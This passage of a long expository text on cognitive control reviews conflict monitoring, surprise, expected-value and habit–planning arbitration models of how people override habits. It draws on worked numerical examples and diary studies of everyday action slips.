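| After two congruent trials | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| After three congruent trials | 1.22 | 0.89 |

Control can fall without a separate term in the equation, because it moves towards αE + β, which is low when energy is low. At a C of 1.2, any trial with an energy below about 0.027 reduces control. At 1.58 the threshold is about 0.11, so strong control declines unless conflict continues. If conflict vanished, C would approach 1.08, with 0.96 for each side, which is close to an even spread of attention.

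Relaxing control helps on congruent trials, where the flankers point to the correct response and broad attention makes responding faster. After an incongruent trial, the simulated participant was faster on incongruent trials and slower on congruent ones, reproducing the congruency sequence effect that Gratton and colleagues found in people in 1992. The loop could also explain how control is withdrawn with practice, since control declines gradually as a task produces less conflict, without any separate decision to reduce it.

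### The next trial and the present one

The equation uses the energy of a whole trial to set control for the next one, so a high value comes too late to correct the trial that produced it. This suits a laboratory task in which similar problems come every few seconds, but it would help Norman much less, since he reaches the turn for the fish store only once per drive.

Botvinick and colleagues considered whether the ACC might instead bring in extra control while a conflict was still going on. They rejected this idea, partly because they knew of no data showing that control could adjust so quickly.

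Later work gives more support to fast adjustment. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021) cites studies in which conflict changed the response threshold within a trial, such as when people chose between two options of similar value. A higher threshold delays the response and gives the weaker but correct option time to catch up. One of those studies, by Frank and colleagues in 2015, combined scalp recordings with brain imaging and linked activity in and around the ACC to how strongly conflict changed the threshold. Nozari describes a similar possibility in speech, where high conflict between words could prolong selection until the conflict falls below a certain level.

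These adjustments affect caution, whereas the flanker loop redirects attention, so the 2001 equation describes only part of what conflict may do. In Norman's errand, a delay could prevent the slip if the turn to the store were already competing with the way home.

### What the researchers fitted

The first study added no free parameters. Botvinick and colleagues took existing models with their original settings and calculated energy, their measure of conflict, from the models' activations, so they couldn't adjust the measure to fit the brain data. They did choose the models, however, and acknowledged that the choice wasn't neutral, because all of them assume the kind of parallel, interactive processing that the hypothesis depends on.

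In the second study, Botvinick and colleagues fitted the models by choosing λ, α and β and setting limits on control for each task. They also reduced the noise in the flanker model from 0.05 to 0.035 and weakened some connections in the Stroop model from 4.0 to 3.0. These changes improved the quantitative fit, but the general pattern of results didn't depend on them.

| Task | What the loop changes | λ |
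|---|---|---|
| Flanker | How narrowly attention focuses on the centre | 0.5 |
| Stroop | Input to the colour-naming unit | 0.95 |
| Simple choice between two responses | How ready both responses are before the stimulus | 0.75 |

In the simple choice task α was negative, so conflict made both responses less ready. This made the model slower but more accurate, as people tend to be after errors. Fitting the model was harder here because one set of parameters also had to reproduce the similarity between response times on neighbouring trials.

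The differences in λ are large. The latest trial determines half of the new control level when λ is 0.5, but only a twentieth when λ is 0.95. The simulations show that a conflict loop can produce each pattern of behaviour, but not that a single loop with fixed settings produces them all. Blais and colleagues call for one model that does so, preferably with one set of parameters.

Blais and colleagues also identified a result that the Stroop loop couldn't reproduce. In 2003, Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels had made some words mostly congruent and others mostly incongruent, while keeping the whole list half congruent. People showed more interference for the mostly congruent words. The loop can't explain this because it strengthens colour naming equally for all words.

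To confirm this, Blais and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated lists through their own version of the model. Interference was nearly the same for mostly congruent items (164.2 processing cycles) and mostly incongruent ones (163.5). When they let conflict adjust attention separately for each colour, interference was 191.5 cycles for mostly congruent items and 161.3 for mostly incongruent ones. This version also reproduced the effect of changing the proportion of congruent trials in a whole list. Conflict could therefore still serve as the signal, but the adjustment to attention had to be more specific than in the 2001 model.

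In Botvinick and colleagues' simulations, conflict changed the strength of control but not its target, which they assumed the task instructions had already set. They noted that a monitor could also convey where a conflict had occurred and which responses were involved, if the brain measured conflict in enough detail. They had no data showing how detailed the brain's measurement is.

Botvinick and colleagues were cautious about how the brain might measure conflict. One simple possibility is that competing responses excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, so a monitor only has to register how active the pool is. Evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) then changes control was still indirect in 2001, resting on strong ACC activity before shifts in behaviour and on the area's connections to regions involved in control. They proposed testing the link by damaging or stimulating the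 ACC.

### A habit that runs unopposed

Under the formula for energy, if one of two responses has an activation of zero, energy is zero however strong the other is. Suppose that Norman's habit of driving home has an activation of 0.9 as he reaches the turn, and that he has forgotten the fish, so turning has an activation of 0. The monitor then registers no conflict. If he faintly remembers the fish and turning reaches 0.1, energy is 0.09. If turning reaches 0.6, energy rises to 0.54. The signal therefore grows as Norman remembers the fish more strongly, and is missing when he has forgotten it and most needs a warning.

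The monitor can strengthen control only after something else has activated the alternative response. In the Stroop task, the ink colour and the instruction to name it activate that response together, and in the flanker task the middle letter does. When the model makes an error, it continues to process the letters, which then activate the right response and create a conflict with the wrong one. In Norman's example, nothing on the road home activates the intention to get fish in this way.

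The feedback loop could make matters worse. With the flanker settings, each conflict-free trial halves the distance between C and its lowest level of 1.08, so a C of 1.58 falls to about 1.10 after five such trials. Those settings describe brief laboratory trials, so the numbers don't apply to driving, but control should fall there too. If no other response has competed with a habit for years, control would be at its lowest when the habit is wrong.

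The earlier Stroop figures give a similar result. If control fails completely, leaving the ink unit at 0.3 and the word unit at 0.9, "red" receives 0.45 and "green" receives 2.25. The wrong response wins easily, with less competition than when control was only somewhat weak. By these figures, conflict rises as control begins to fail and drops again once it has failed. The 2001 simulations didn't test complete failure. When Botvinick and colleagues let conflict adjust the colour-naming unit, they kept its input between 0.5 and 1, so the simulated participant never forgot the task even when focus weakened.

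A self-steering vehicle that they describe shows that detecting conflict depends on the alternative response being active. In 1992 Pomerleau used a neural network to steer the vehicle from video camera images. On an ordinary road, activity across the network's output units formed a single smooth hump around the chosen direction. At a fork, both roads activated steering responses and the hump lost its usual shape. The program measured this distortion and used it to signal that the network needed outside guidance. If the network had been trained so heavily on one road that the other activated no response, the hump would have looked normal and the program would not have signaled for guidance.

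Botvinick and colleagues didn't discuss unopposed habits as such, but a reply can be drawn from their General Discussion. They didn't intend conflict monitoring as a complete account of the ACC, which also responds to pain and apparently to feedback about errors. They therefore proposed that the ACC assesses the need for control in several ways, some based on external events and some on internal conflict. A broader monitor of this kind could detect some unopposed habits. The professor who walked to the closed door had no competing response in progress, but he learned from the barrier that his routine had failed.

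Botvinick and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of this reply. Conflict can give warning before an error, whereas pain and negative feedback arrive only after something has gone wrong. An unopposed habit produces no conflict, so a person can detect the mistake only afterwards, as Norman would when he got home without the fish.

They also left open whether the monitor detects conflict outside the response layer. They measured energy there because selecting a response is central to the tasks they simulated, but they thought the ACC might also respond to conflicts in perception or between tasks. A monitor that covered tasks could detect a clash between going home and buying fish before either goal affected the steering. But the errand would still have to be active in Norman's mind when he reached the junction.

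## Rival accounts of the trigger: surprise, expected value and uncertainty

An override signal is any quantity whose rise causes a system to stop or reconsider its default response. Other researchers have proposed override signals that, unlike conflict, can rise even when no other response is competing with the habit. In some theories, the brain compares what follows an action with what usually follows it. In others, it weighs the benefit of control against the effort it takes, or tracks whether habit or planning has recently made better predictions.

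### Learning where errors are likely

In 2005 Brown and Braver proposed that the ACC learns how likely an error is in a given situation and becomes more active when an error is likely. The announcement of the study by Washington University in St. Louis, *Brain region learns to anticipate risk, provides early warnings*, describes the ACC as an early warning system. If that is right, the ACC can warn of an error before the person acts, even when no other response is competing with the habit.

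The evidence came from the change-signal task, which *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor* (Alexander and Brown, 2011) describes in detail. A participant sees an arrow and presses the left or right button to match it. On a third of trials, a second arrow appears above the first, and the participant has to cancel the first response and press the other button. When the arrows are one colour, the second arrow comes so late that people fail about half the time, whereas with the other colour it comes earlier and they fail about 5 percent of the time. The colour is therefore an implicit cue to the risk of error.

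The most informative trials are those in which participants saw only one arrow and responded to it correctly. Even on these trials, the ACC was more active for the risky colour.

A signal of this kind depends on past errors. If Norman had often missed the turn to the fish store, the junction itself might come to trigger the signal in time to warn him. If he had never missed it, he would associate the junction with a safe drive and get no warning. The error-likelihood account therefore explains how people grow wary of a habit that has led to errors in circumstances they recognise, but not how they first notice that a habit no longer fits.

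### When the usual result doesn't come

Alexander and Brown's predicted response-outcome model extends the idea from errors to outcomes of every kind. It learns which combinations of response and outcome tend to follow a situation. In the change-signal task there are four: a "go" or a "change" response, each of which can be correct or wrong. For each combination the model holds a separate prediction, which grows stronger as the expected moment approaches. If the outcome occurs, it cancels the prediction. If it doesn't, the prediction stays active, and the model adds up whatever remains:

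ω = Σᵢ max(Vᵢ − rᵢ, 0)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of the prediction for outcome i, and rᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Alexander and Brown call the total, ω, negative surprise. "Negative" means only that a predicted outcome did not occur, so an expected pain that never comes counts the same as a missing reward. The model computes positive surprise separately, for events that occur without being predicted.

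Suppose the professor who walked to the closed door has used it for years and predicts, to use invented numbers, with a strength of 0.95 that it will open and 0.05 that it won't. If it opens, the prediction that it won't is unmet, so ω is 0.05. If it is closed, the prediction that it will open is unmet, so ω is 0.95. For a door that opens half the time, ω is 0.5 either way.

Failure is most surprising when a habit is most dependable, because each success strengthens the prediction of another. Practice therefore strengthens a surprise signal, even though it weakens a conflict signal by removing competition between responses. In the model's simulations of the change-signal task, errors likewise produce more surprise under the colour that usually goes with correct responses. This agrees with brain-imaging results that earlier models hadn't explained.

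In the surprise model, the professor does notice his unopposed habit, but only when he reaches the door, because an outcome can't be detected as missing until it is due.

Norman's drive is harder to explain, because taking the road home usually gets him home, as it does here. Alexander and Brown distinguish unexpected outcomes from unintended ones, which most experiments do not separate because errors are usually both. Their model responds to unexpected outcomes, so when they simulated a task with errors on 70 percent of trials, correct responses produced the larger signal. Norman's arrival at his own house is unintended but entirely expected, so by this formula it produces almost no surprise. To be surprised, he would have to predict something further, such as fish in the kitchen, and then find it missing.

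A later version of the model may allow earlier warnings. In *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (2014), Alexander and Brown showed that the model can also learn to predict events that don't depend on the person's own actions. An unfamiliar sign at the far end of the corridor could then surprise the professor before he tried the door. This would help only if the surroundings had changed, and on Norman's road they hadn't.

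The 2011 model also explains the effects of conflict without assuming that responses compete. When the letters in a flanker task point to different responses, the model predicts both, and the two predictions add up to more activity than one. To show that competition was unnecessary, Alexander and Brown removed the inhibition between the model's response units and had it make both responses at once, and the signal still rose.

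*Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a review, credits the model with simulating the area's sensitivity to conflict, errors, pain and reward prediction errors, which are differences between expected and actual outcomes. Alexander and Brown fitted seven free parameters to ten behavioural measurements, eight response times and two error rates, and kept the settings for most of the other simulations. They didn't fit the parameters to brain data, which avoids the circularity of testing the model on the same data used to tune it. But they treated their brain predictions as qualitative, and reproducing the direction of many known effects is a looser test than predicting their size. One of their new predictions was more specific: delaying feedback by 400 milliseconds on a fifth of trials should increase the signal even when the feedback's content is exactly what the participant expected.

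### What surprise does to the habit

In the 2011 model, surprise affected behaviour only slightly and indirectly, by changing the rate of learning. A large surprise made the model learn more slowly from the event that caused it, which may seem backwards. Alexander and Brown reasoned that a rare failure in a stable setting is more likely to be noise than a real change. Slower learning is sensible if someone has locked the professor's door by accident, but it is a poor response to months of renovation.

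Brown and Alexander, in *Foraging Value, Risk Avoidance, and Multiple Control Signals*, later gave surprise a more direct role. They asked why the brain would keep such a detailed record of which outcome had failed to occur, only to reduce it to one number that adjusts learning. In their revision, surprise after a bad outcome quickly builds an inhibitory connection to the response that led to it:

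W(t + 1) = 0.25 W(t) + YTω

W is the strength of the inhibition and t is the trial number. T is 1 if the person made that response and 0 otherwise. Y is positive for a bad outcome and negative for a good one, so a pleasant surprise briefly encourages the response.

Suppose the closed door produces a surprise of 0.95 and Y is 1. The inhibition of the habit is 0.95 on the next trial. If the professor doesn't try the door again, the inhibition falls to 0.24 on the following trial and 0.06 on the one after. It blocks the habit firmly for a trial or two and is almost gone by the fourth. The equation counts trials, not hours, so we can't tell from it whether the inhibition would last until he walks to work again the next morning.

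A lasting change requires the model's slower learning. Brown and Alexander modified this learning too, so that its predictions reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. These predictions act before the response, and they can excite an alternative as well as inhibit the habit. At first the signal can only react to the closed door, but over several failures it comes to warn of it in advance. Because this learning takes repeated failures, it can't prevent a mistake that happens once and can't be undone.

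### Whether an override is worth the effort

A person can notice that a habit is wrong and continue anyway, as some of Stroop's students may have done with the errors they left uncorrected. A theory of surprise explains only how people notice the problem, not how they decide whether to act on it. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed an account of that decision in *The expected value of control*. Their account incorporates the 2001 conflict theory, which Botvinick and Cohen had both worked on.

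They describe a control signal by its identity, such as "name the ink colour", and its intensity, meaning how strongly it pushes behaviour away from the default. The expected value of a control signal is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The state covers the surroundings and the person's own condition. The formula multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that signal, adds the results and subtracts the cost of the effort. In this proposal, the ACC compares the candidate signals and specifies the one with the highest total, and other areas then carry it out.

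Suppose that control raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95, that using it subtracts 2 from the expected value, and that failure is worth nothing. With a prize of 10, control is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, against 6.0 for leaving the habit alone, so control is the better option. With a prize of 4, control is worth 1.8, against 2.4 for the habit, so leaving the habit alone is better. The two options are equal at a prize of about 5.7.

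People can also choose how hard to try. The next table adds a moderate level of control and a very small prize, again with invented numbers.

| Control | Chance of success | Cost | Value, prize of 1 | Value, prize of 4 | Value, prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 6.00 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 7.40 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 2 | −1.05 | 1.80 | 7.50 |

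The best choice moves from no control to moderate to strong control as the prize grows, so a person can experience conflict and sensibly do nothing about it when the prize is too small. By contrast, in the 2001 loop for the Stroop and flanker tasks, more conflict always led to more control.

Shenhav and colleagues define the value of an outcome as its immediate reward plus a discounted share of the best expected value of control available afterwards. An error that closes off a later opportunity therefore lowers value by more than the immediate reward lost.

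The theory depends on effort being unpleasant in its own right, and there is behavioural evidence that it is. Dreisbach and Fischer (2012), in *The role of affect and reward in the conflict-triggered adjustment*, describe an experiment in which people choosing between decks of cards drew less often from the one that made them switch tasks more frequently. Shenhav and colleagues cite findings that people will even give up some reward to avoid a demanding task.

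### Conflict as one input among several

In Shenhav and colleagues' theory, conflict is one of several signs that control is too weak, along with slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain. They still see a particular advantage in conflict, because the brain can detect it even when nobody provides feedback.

Conflict may also enter the calculation because people dislike it. Dreisbach and Fischer showed participants a Stroop word, then asked them to judge whether a second item was positive or negative. Participants recognised negative items faster after incongruent words and positive items faster after congruent ones. In a follow-up, people more often judged neutral items, including Chinese characters, to be negative after an incongruent word. Another study found no bodily signs of displeasure, such as changes in skin conductance or pupil size. On balance, the evidence suggests that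 conflict is mildly unpleasant. If so, avoiding it is one of the benefits of control.

Dreisbach and Fischer also found adjustment without competing responses. When people judged the size of numbers written as words, a hard-to-read font slowed them less if the previous word had also been hard to read. Difficulty alone seems able to trigger some of the adjustment that the 2001 theory attributed to conflict.

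When a habit stops fitting, it is less likely to succeed without control, so the value of control should rise, but only if the person registers the change. Suppose that catching the turn to the fish store is worth 10 to Norman and that the effort of watching for it subtracts 0.5. If he has forgotten the errand, he might put the chance that today calls for a detour at 1 in 100. Watching then gains him 0.1 on average, which is too little to justify the effort. If he remembers the errand, watching has a net value of 9.5. The calculation is correct in both cases, but in the first it uses a probability that doesn't take the errand into account.

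Shenhav and colleagues allow for this kind of information. They write that instructions, threats, signs of a new reward, falling returns from the present task, and remembering another task that needs doing can all prompt a change of task. Norman needs the last of these. The theory explains what should happen once he remembers the fish, but not what makes him remember it.

### Does the homunculus come back?

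Conflict monitoring avoids a homunculus because, as Dreisbach and Fischer point out, a conflict detector doesn't need information about the correct response. A system that estimates the expected value of control needs much more information, namely the possible outcomes of every candidate signal, their probabilities and values, and the effort required. It also needs some of this information for future situations.

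Shenhav and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the work among brain areas. Other areas supply the values, the ACC combines them, and the lateral prefrontal cortex and other structures carry out the result, so no single part has to understand the task. They also note that the expected value of control generalises the Q-value, which in reinforcement learning (the theory of learning from reward) is the value of an action in a given situation. Fairly simple programs can learn Q-values by trial and error. An estimate of this kind does not require an inner agent that understands the task, but it will be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where people most need it.

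The paper on the expected value of control closes with open questions, including how neural mechanisms could estimate that value, perhaps only approximately, and what resources the estimation might use. That last question threatens a regress, because if the calculation is demanding, something has to decide when to make it. The theory already contains one way out, since a chosen control signal stays in force until monitoring detects a change in the state that makes it no longer the best one. A simple process that uses few resources can detect that change, and conflict and surprise are both candidates. But then the expected value of control determines how strongly to respond to an alarm, and what raises the alarm is still unexplained.

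### Trusting the more reliable system

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed that the brain has two ways of valuing an action and asked how it should choose between them when they disagree.

The habit system stores one number for each action in each situation, its long-run worth, which Daw and colleagues call a cached value. Looking it up is quick, but the number doesn't record which outcome made the action good, so it doesn't change when that outcome loses its appeal. The planning system works out an action's value afresh by searching a tree of consequences, such as a series of steps that leads to food. If the food is no longer wanted, the value changes at once. Kool et al. (2018) note that such flexibility always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value.

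Each system also estimates its own uncertainty. In Daw and colleagues' model, the more certain system supplies the value of each action, even if the other system's value is higher. When they simulated a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food compartment, control shifted with training.

Early in training, planning gives more certain estimates than cached values do, because it uses experience more efficiently. Discovering where the food is immediately changes the planned value of every step that leads there, whereas cached values update slowly, working back one step at a time. Both systems improve with long training, but neither becomes perfectly certain, because each allows for changes in the world. Planning also adds some error with every additional step of the search. The table shows a simplified version with invented uncertainties, in which each planning step adds 0.005.

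| Situation | Planning | Habit | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training, two steps from food | 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.030 | 0.035 | Planning |
| Long training, two steps from food | 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.016 | 0.012 | Habit |
| Long training, one step from food | 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011 | 0.012 | Planning |

This pattern matches what Daw and colleagues concluded from experiments with rats, although they found the evidence for actions close to the reward less persuasive. In their simulations, planning also kept control for longer when two actions led to two different foods, because the rat's experience was spread over more possibilities. The theory explains why habits take over in simple, well-practised routines, which accounts based on conflict or surprise do not address.

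It also predicts that a habit can persist after its reward has lost its value. Suppose the experimenter makes the food unappealing and then tests the rat without delivering any. The planning system immediately computes that pressing is no longer worthwhile. But the habit system's uncertainty hasn't changed, because nothing has contradicted its stored value, so it keeps control and the rat keeps pressing. Arbitration depends on how certain each system is, so the disagreement between them has no effect, even though an observer might take it for an obvious warning.

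Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the burden of planning matters because a long search is a source of error, whereas Shenhav and colleagues count the effort itself against planning. When planning is accurate but tiring, arbitration by uncertainty therefore favours planning, while the expected value of control may favour the habit.

### From uncertainty to recent mistakes

Later models estimate each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors, so a habit can lose control of behavior when its predictions start to fail. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* defines the habit system's error as the difference between expected and actual reward, and the planning system's error as 1 minus the probability that system had assigned to the situation that followed. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies this approach to obsessive-compulsive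 disorder. Its model estimates the habit system's uncertainty from the size of its reward errors, regardless of whether the reward was better or worse than expected.

This might work through a running average of errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dependable habit has an average error of 0.05, planning's average error stays at 0.30, and each new error counts for a fifth of the updated average. If the habit then begins to fail completely, with an error of 1 each time, its average rises to 0.24 after one failure and 0.39 after two, so control passes to planning after the second failure. The published models use more elaborate estimates. The habit's long record of success keeps it in control after a single failure, whereas surprise is greatest at the first failure.

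When the world changes, planning can be wrong as well as habit. The closed door contradicts the professor's stored value for walking there, but it also contradicts his mental map of the building, in which the door opens. Planning gains the advantage over habit only if it is corrected faster, which it should be, because seeing the closed door once is enough to update the map.

Tests in people support the general principle. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, participants could learn from their own results or by watching someone else. They relied more on whichever source had been more reliable, and those whose choices best fitted the arbitration model shifted the most. However, people differed in how they used the two strategies, and the arbitration model was not the best fit for everyone. The experiment also compared two ways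 of learning, not habit and planning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) did study habit-like and planned choice in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*. They reported that the effect of uncertainty on arbitration depends on the task's complexity, so reliability alone doesn't determine which system controls behaviour.

Researchers have since applied arbitration to a different uncertainty, about what exactly a person has learned. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* gives the example of someone who gets coffee from a new machine by pressing a flashing button on the left of the screen. Next time, they could press the left button again or press whichever button is flashing. The paper suggests that the brain runs a model of each rule and follows the one that has predicted better. Someone whose habit is "press left" can't discover the mistake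 until the flashing moves to another button, because until then both models predict the same result.

### Timing

None of these signals would reliably stop Norman before his first missed turn. No other action is competing with his habit, his surroundings are familiar, the drive is going as usual, and this route has reliably got him home before. Remembering to buy the fish would change the calculation, but each account assumes that memory without explaining it. The signals differ more in which cases they can detect and how early they can detect them.

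| Signal | When it becomes available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Response conflict | While responses are competing, often before the action | A habit with no active rival |
| Learned likelihood of error | When a cue linked to past errors appears | A first failure, or one without a familiar cue |
| Surprise at a missing outcome | When the usual outcome is due | A wrong habit that still has its usual outcome |
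| Expected value of control | When monitoring registers a change in the situation | Any change that monitoring misses; errors that cost less than the effort of preventing them |
| Relative reliability of habit and planning | Before the action, but based on earlier results | A sudden change after a long run of success |

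## Everyday slips: what diaries of errors show

Diaries of everyday slips provide a rough check on whether the warning comes before or after an action, because people can record how they discovered a slip as well as what they did.

### The collections

The psychologist James Reason and his colleagues ran several diary studies of absent-minded slips between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, according to *From little slips to big disasters* (2017). In a later replication, *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007), 189 volunteers kept a diary for a week and recorded an average of 6.4 slips each, a little under one a day. The number varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 4.9.

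The number of slips didn't correlate with how stressed the volunteers felt, and correlated only weakly with their scores on a questionnaire about memory failures. The study had a clinical purpose. People often complain of absent-mindedness after a minor head injury or whiplash, and keeping a diary can reassure them that they slip less often than they think.

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarises Sellen's 1990 analysis of a diary study in which 75 people reported all the errors they made during the day and how they detected them. The nearly 600 errors in Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* apparently come from the same diaries, which would make about eight per person. They range from clumsy movements to forgotten tasks and errors of judgment, so many aren't action slips.

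In a smaller study, *Memory Problems at Work*, Eldridge, Sellen and Bekerian (1992) collected 182 memory problems over about six weeks from staff at two research institutions in Cambridge, England. Most people wrote their problems down, but two carried a tape recorder for about a week and dictated them. The researchers classed 44 as action slips.

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents. He had collected 200 of them himself and took others from Reason's work and from accident reports. Of the slips he collected himself, he used only those that the person who made them or an observer had recorded immediately.

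### Norman's classification

Norman sorted slips by whether the person went wrong in forming the intention, in activating the schemas that should carry it out, or in triggering those schemas at the right moment. The table gives examples from his paper.

| Where the action goes wrong | Type of slip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Misreading the situation (mode error) | Picking up a ringing office phone and bellowing "Come in" |
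| Forming the intention | Specifying the act too loosely (description error) | Throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
| Activating schemas | A familiar routine takes over (capture error) | Going upstairs to change for dinner and getting into bed |
| Activating schemas | Something in view intrudes | Dialling the number of the room in front of you instead of a phone number |
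| Activating schemas | The intention fades | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
| Triggering schemas | A thought comes out as an action | Counting steps on a run and answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |
| Triggering schemas | A thought replaces an action | Thinking of asking for more coffee, never asking, and later complaining that there is none |

Norman warns that most slips have several causes and that many fit more than one class. The person who bellowed at the phone may have misread the situation, or the habit of answering a knock at the door may have taken over. Counts of slips by type therefore depend partly on the judgment of whoever sorts them.

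Norman also considers failures to act harder to detect than wrong actions. Someone standing at the refrigerator with nothing to do there will soon realise that something is wrong, but someone who thought of asking for coffee and never asked has done nothing odd. If the person forgets the intention as well as the action, Norman adds, even an onlooker has little chance of noticing the error.

### How a habit captures an action

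Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." In an example William James described in 1890, a person goes to change for dinner and ends up in bed. Both activities start with taking off clothes in the bedroom, but then the dinner guest has to do something different from what usually follows. If his mind is elsewhere at that point, he continues the usual sequence.

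The example has the three conditions that make a capture error likely. The intended action shares its first steps or its setting with another routine, that routine is stronger, and the person's attention is elsewhere when the two diverge. Reason thought a routine's strength depended on how often and how recently it had achieved its result. In one of his cases, someone on their way to the garage to get the car stopped in the back porch and put on their Wellington boots and gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden.

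This person may not have gardened more often than they drove. One of Norman's own examples fits a definition based on frequency even less well. Someone who had recently been playing cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King", though almost everyone has counted from 10 to 11 far more often than from 10 to jack. Recent use can apparently make up for a large difference in practice, at least for a while.

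A reminder doesn't always prevent a slip. One person in the study by Eldridge and colleagues meant to print a document on the way out of work and took the disk along to do so, but left the building "on automatic pilot" without printing anything.

Estimates of how common such slips are vary widely. Mylopoulos cites diary studies by Reason in which habit intrusions, her term for slips of this kind, account for up to 40 percent of the total. Eldridge and colleagues counted 4 capture errors among the 44 action slips they analysed, or 9 percent. They had asked people to report memory problems and used different categories, so the difference may come mostly from the methods.

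Mylopoulos describes two ways attention could fail when a habit intrudes. The person may fail to suppress the habit, or may stop keeping the present task in mind. A conflict monitor could detect only the first failure, because only then are the task and the habit still competing.

Mylopoulos thinks that lapses in keeping the task in mind explain more, and cites a 1999 experiment by Manly and colleagues. Participants pressed a key for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. People who reported more everyday slips on a questionnaire did worse. When the researchers changed the task so that it required less sustained attention, for example by putting the 3s closer together, people who slipped often no longer scored differently from people who slipped rarely, although everyone still had to hold back on the 3s. This evidence is indirect, since it relates a laboratory score to self-reports. But if Mylopoulos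 is right, many capture errors happen when conflict is weakest.

### What makes something a slip

To notice a slip, a person has to compare what they are doing with what they intend, so it matters which intention counts. Philosophers disagree about how slips relate to intentions.

Mylopoulos argues that a slip conflicts with what the person intends to do now, rather than with a plan for later, but not every such conflict is a slip. Someone who means to cross the street but is too lost in thought to see the light turn green hasn't slipped, because they haven't acted. A novice gymnast who tries a first cartwheel and does a handstand instead hasn't slipped either, because slips occur in actions that people already know how to do. An expert golfer whose wrist jerks during an easy putt also hasn't slipped. According to one influential theory, the jerk comes from too much attention, whereas slips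 come from too little.

This account fits a person who pours orange juice on their cereal while meaning to pour milk. It fits Norman's missed turn less well. He had decided earlier to buy fish, and if that intention never became active again at the junction, he resembles the daydreamer at the light, except that he kept driving. Mylopoulos still counts driving past the store as a slip, so her definition seems to require that the earlier plan remain in force in some way even when the person isn't thinking about it.

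The philosopher Santiago Amaya connects slips more closely with intentions. He argues that habits are ways of carrying out intentions that have worked before, so a person who slips is still doing various things intentionally. The person with the orange juice intentionally reaches for a carton, opens it and pours it into the bowl. Mylopoulos accepts that the intention shapes the slip, since someone who meant to eat a spoonful of cereal would have done something else. But she objects that a disposition to act in familiar ways doesn't explain much until we know what underlies it. In her explanation, the person activates the right schema for pouring, but attention supplies it with the location of the wrong carton.

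On either view, much of what a person does during a slip matches what they intended, which helps explain why people miss their slips. Someone who checked only whether something was going into the bowl would notice nothing wrong.

Norman had identified this problem in 1981. He describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the outside mirror but said "window" instead, and repeated the request several times to the confused passenger without noticing the error. Norman suggests that the driver's monitoring checked only whether the word was spoken properly, which it was. Because comparing an intention such as "drive home" directly with a movement of the hands on the wheel would be extremely complex, he concludes that people need separate comparisons at many levels, from the overall aim down to the movement.

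In *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, Köster (2021) offers another explanation, that people slip because they retrieve the wrong information about which action leads to which result. If so, someone making a slip would briefly expect the wrong action to work, and might have no reason to doubt it until the result appeared. Köster reports supporting evidence from a new laboratory task, but only in a short conference abstract.

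### How people found out

Sellen distinguished several ways people detect errors. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) illustrate most of them with everyday examples in *Prospective issues for error detection*. The table combines examples from their review and from Norman with the percentages that Alexander reports from Sellen's analysis.

| How the error came to light | Share of errors | Example |
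|---|---|---|
| The action itself | 11.2% | Feeling that a finger has hit the wrong key, without looking at the screen |
| The outcome | 39.5% | Finding last year's date on a letter written in January |
| An obstacle (Sellen's "limiting function") | 7.6% | Being unable to open a door with the wrong key |
| Another person | 15.6% | A listener pointing out that the story was about a boat, not a car |
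| Remembering, after a memory lapse | 26.2% | Suddenly realising that you forgot to buy bread |

People noticed 58.3 percent of the errors from the action, its outcome or an obstacle. They noticed about a fifth of these from the action and the rest from what happened next. At first sight, this favours Alexander and Brown's theory of surprise over conflict monitoring.

The comparison somewhat understates the case for conflict monitoring, because the figures include mistakes as well as slips. A person who makes a mistake is following a bad plan correctly, so only the outcome can reveal the problem. Blavier and colleagues report that people more often detect slips from the action and mistakes from the outcome. The share of slips detected from the action must therefore be higher than one in five, though the percentages don't show by how much.

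Even when people catch an error from the action, they may not be detecting conflict. In Sellen's account they notice a mismatch between what they are doing and what they planned, a comparison that conflict monitoring doesn't need. But a diarist who writes "I caught myself as I was about to pour" can't tell which process was responsible. (Norman collected this one from somebody who nearly poured tea into an empty tomato can beside the cup.)

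Blavier and colleagues describe a person who decides on coffee but makes tea out of habit. While the person's attention is elsewhere, the intention and the action are temporarily disconnected. The person catches the error from the action, but only when their attention returns to the original intention.

To detect a slip from its outcome, a person must expect something, be able to see the effects, be watching for them, and connect the discrepancy with their own action. One woman in Norman's collection meant to pour orange juice into a glass but poured it into the coffee cup next to it. She drank the juice without noticing, and saw the remains in the cup only when she wanted coffee. She could have seen the mistake while she was drinking, but it didn't conflict with anything she wanted until she needed the cup for coffee.

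When dating a letter in January, by contrast, people know that they tend to write the old year, so they check for it. This resembles the learned likelihood of error that Brown and Braver proposed and has the same limitation, since people don't check for errors they have never made.

### Remembering too late

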